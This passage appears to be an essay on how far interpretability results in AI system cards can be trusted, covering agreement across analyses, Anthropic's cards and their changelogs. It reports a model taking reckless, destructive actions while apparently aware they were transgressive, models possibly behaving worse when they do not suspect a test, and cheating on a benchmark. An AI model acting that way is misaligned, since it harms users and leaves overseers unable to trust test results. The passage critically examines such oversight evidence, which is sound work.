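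The outcome depends heavily on which analyses count as defensible. The most common statement is that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers, but most of its share comes from 2,692 analyses with circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections. If a company excluded those analyses on the grounds that their circuits are too large to explain anything, 68% of the rest would place the behaviour in the late layers, which is still below 80% but reverses the answer. A company could also list only choices that it knows will give the same answer, so someone independent would have to approve the list.

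Agreement doesn't rule out a defect either. If a shared library mislabelled the layers, every analysis could contain the same error, and the wrong claim would pass with 100% agreement. A regulator who adopts Mahale's rule should also ask for at least one analysis that uses independent code.

### Interpretability results in system cards

Developers already use interpretability results in system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. According to the card's summary, interpretability analyses indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them.

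That is a claim about what the model knows, which goes further than claiming a steering effect. The relevant features might respond to any text about forbidden actions, including a story about someone else. If they were just as active when the model read such a story, the evidence that the model is aware of its own wrongdoing would be much weaker. The sentence in the summary gives no method or error rate, so someone who reads only the summary can't judge how well the analyses rule out that explanation.

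For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed activations associated with recognising a test. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt. Even if the code is perfect, this experiment can't show which interpretation is right. Comparing how often the unmodified model refuses similar requests in tests and in real use would help.

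It is hard to tell how much such results influence the main decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 draws on a range of capability tests for its judgement on biological and chemical weapons, and refers to a separate risk report for its judgement on misalignment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, one faulty interpretability result would probably not change the decision, but nobody could work out afterwards how much it had contributed.

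Anthropic corrects its system cards in public. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered a web-browsing benchmark score from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better method for detecting cheating flagged nine more answers. According to the card, Anthropic marked those answers as incorrect without repeating the evaluation, and rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up.

Other changelog entries cover smaller matters. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists a single change of wording. Neither changelog mentions a correction to an interpretability analysis. The analyses may have been right, or errors in them may be harder to notice than a misattributed quotation. The format of the Sonnet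 4.6 entry would suit such corrections well. It gives the old value, the new value, the reason for the change and what Anthropic did not rerun.
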